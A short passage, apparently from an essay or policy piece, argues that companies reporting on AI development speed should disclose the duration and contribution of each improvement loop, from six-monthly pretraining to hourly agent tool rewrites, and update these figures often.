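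The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a loop. A company might pretrain a new model every six months, give it further training every few weeks, and let agents rewrite their own tools every hour. Reporting only the six-month figure would make the process look slow even if most of the improvement came from the faster loops. Companies would therefore need to report how long each loop takes and how much it contributes, and update these figures often. An annual report would be little use if the generation time could fall from three months to one week within the year.
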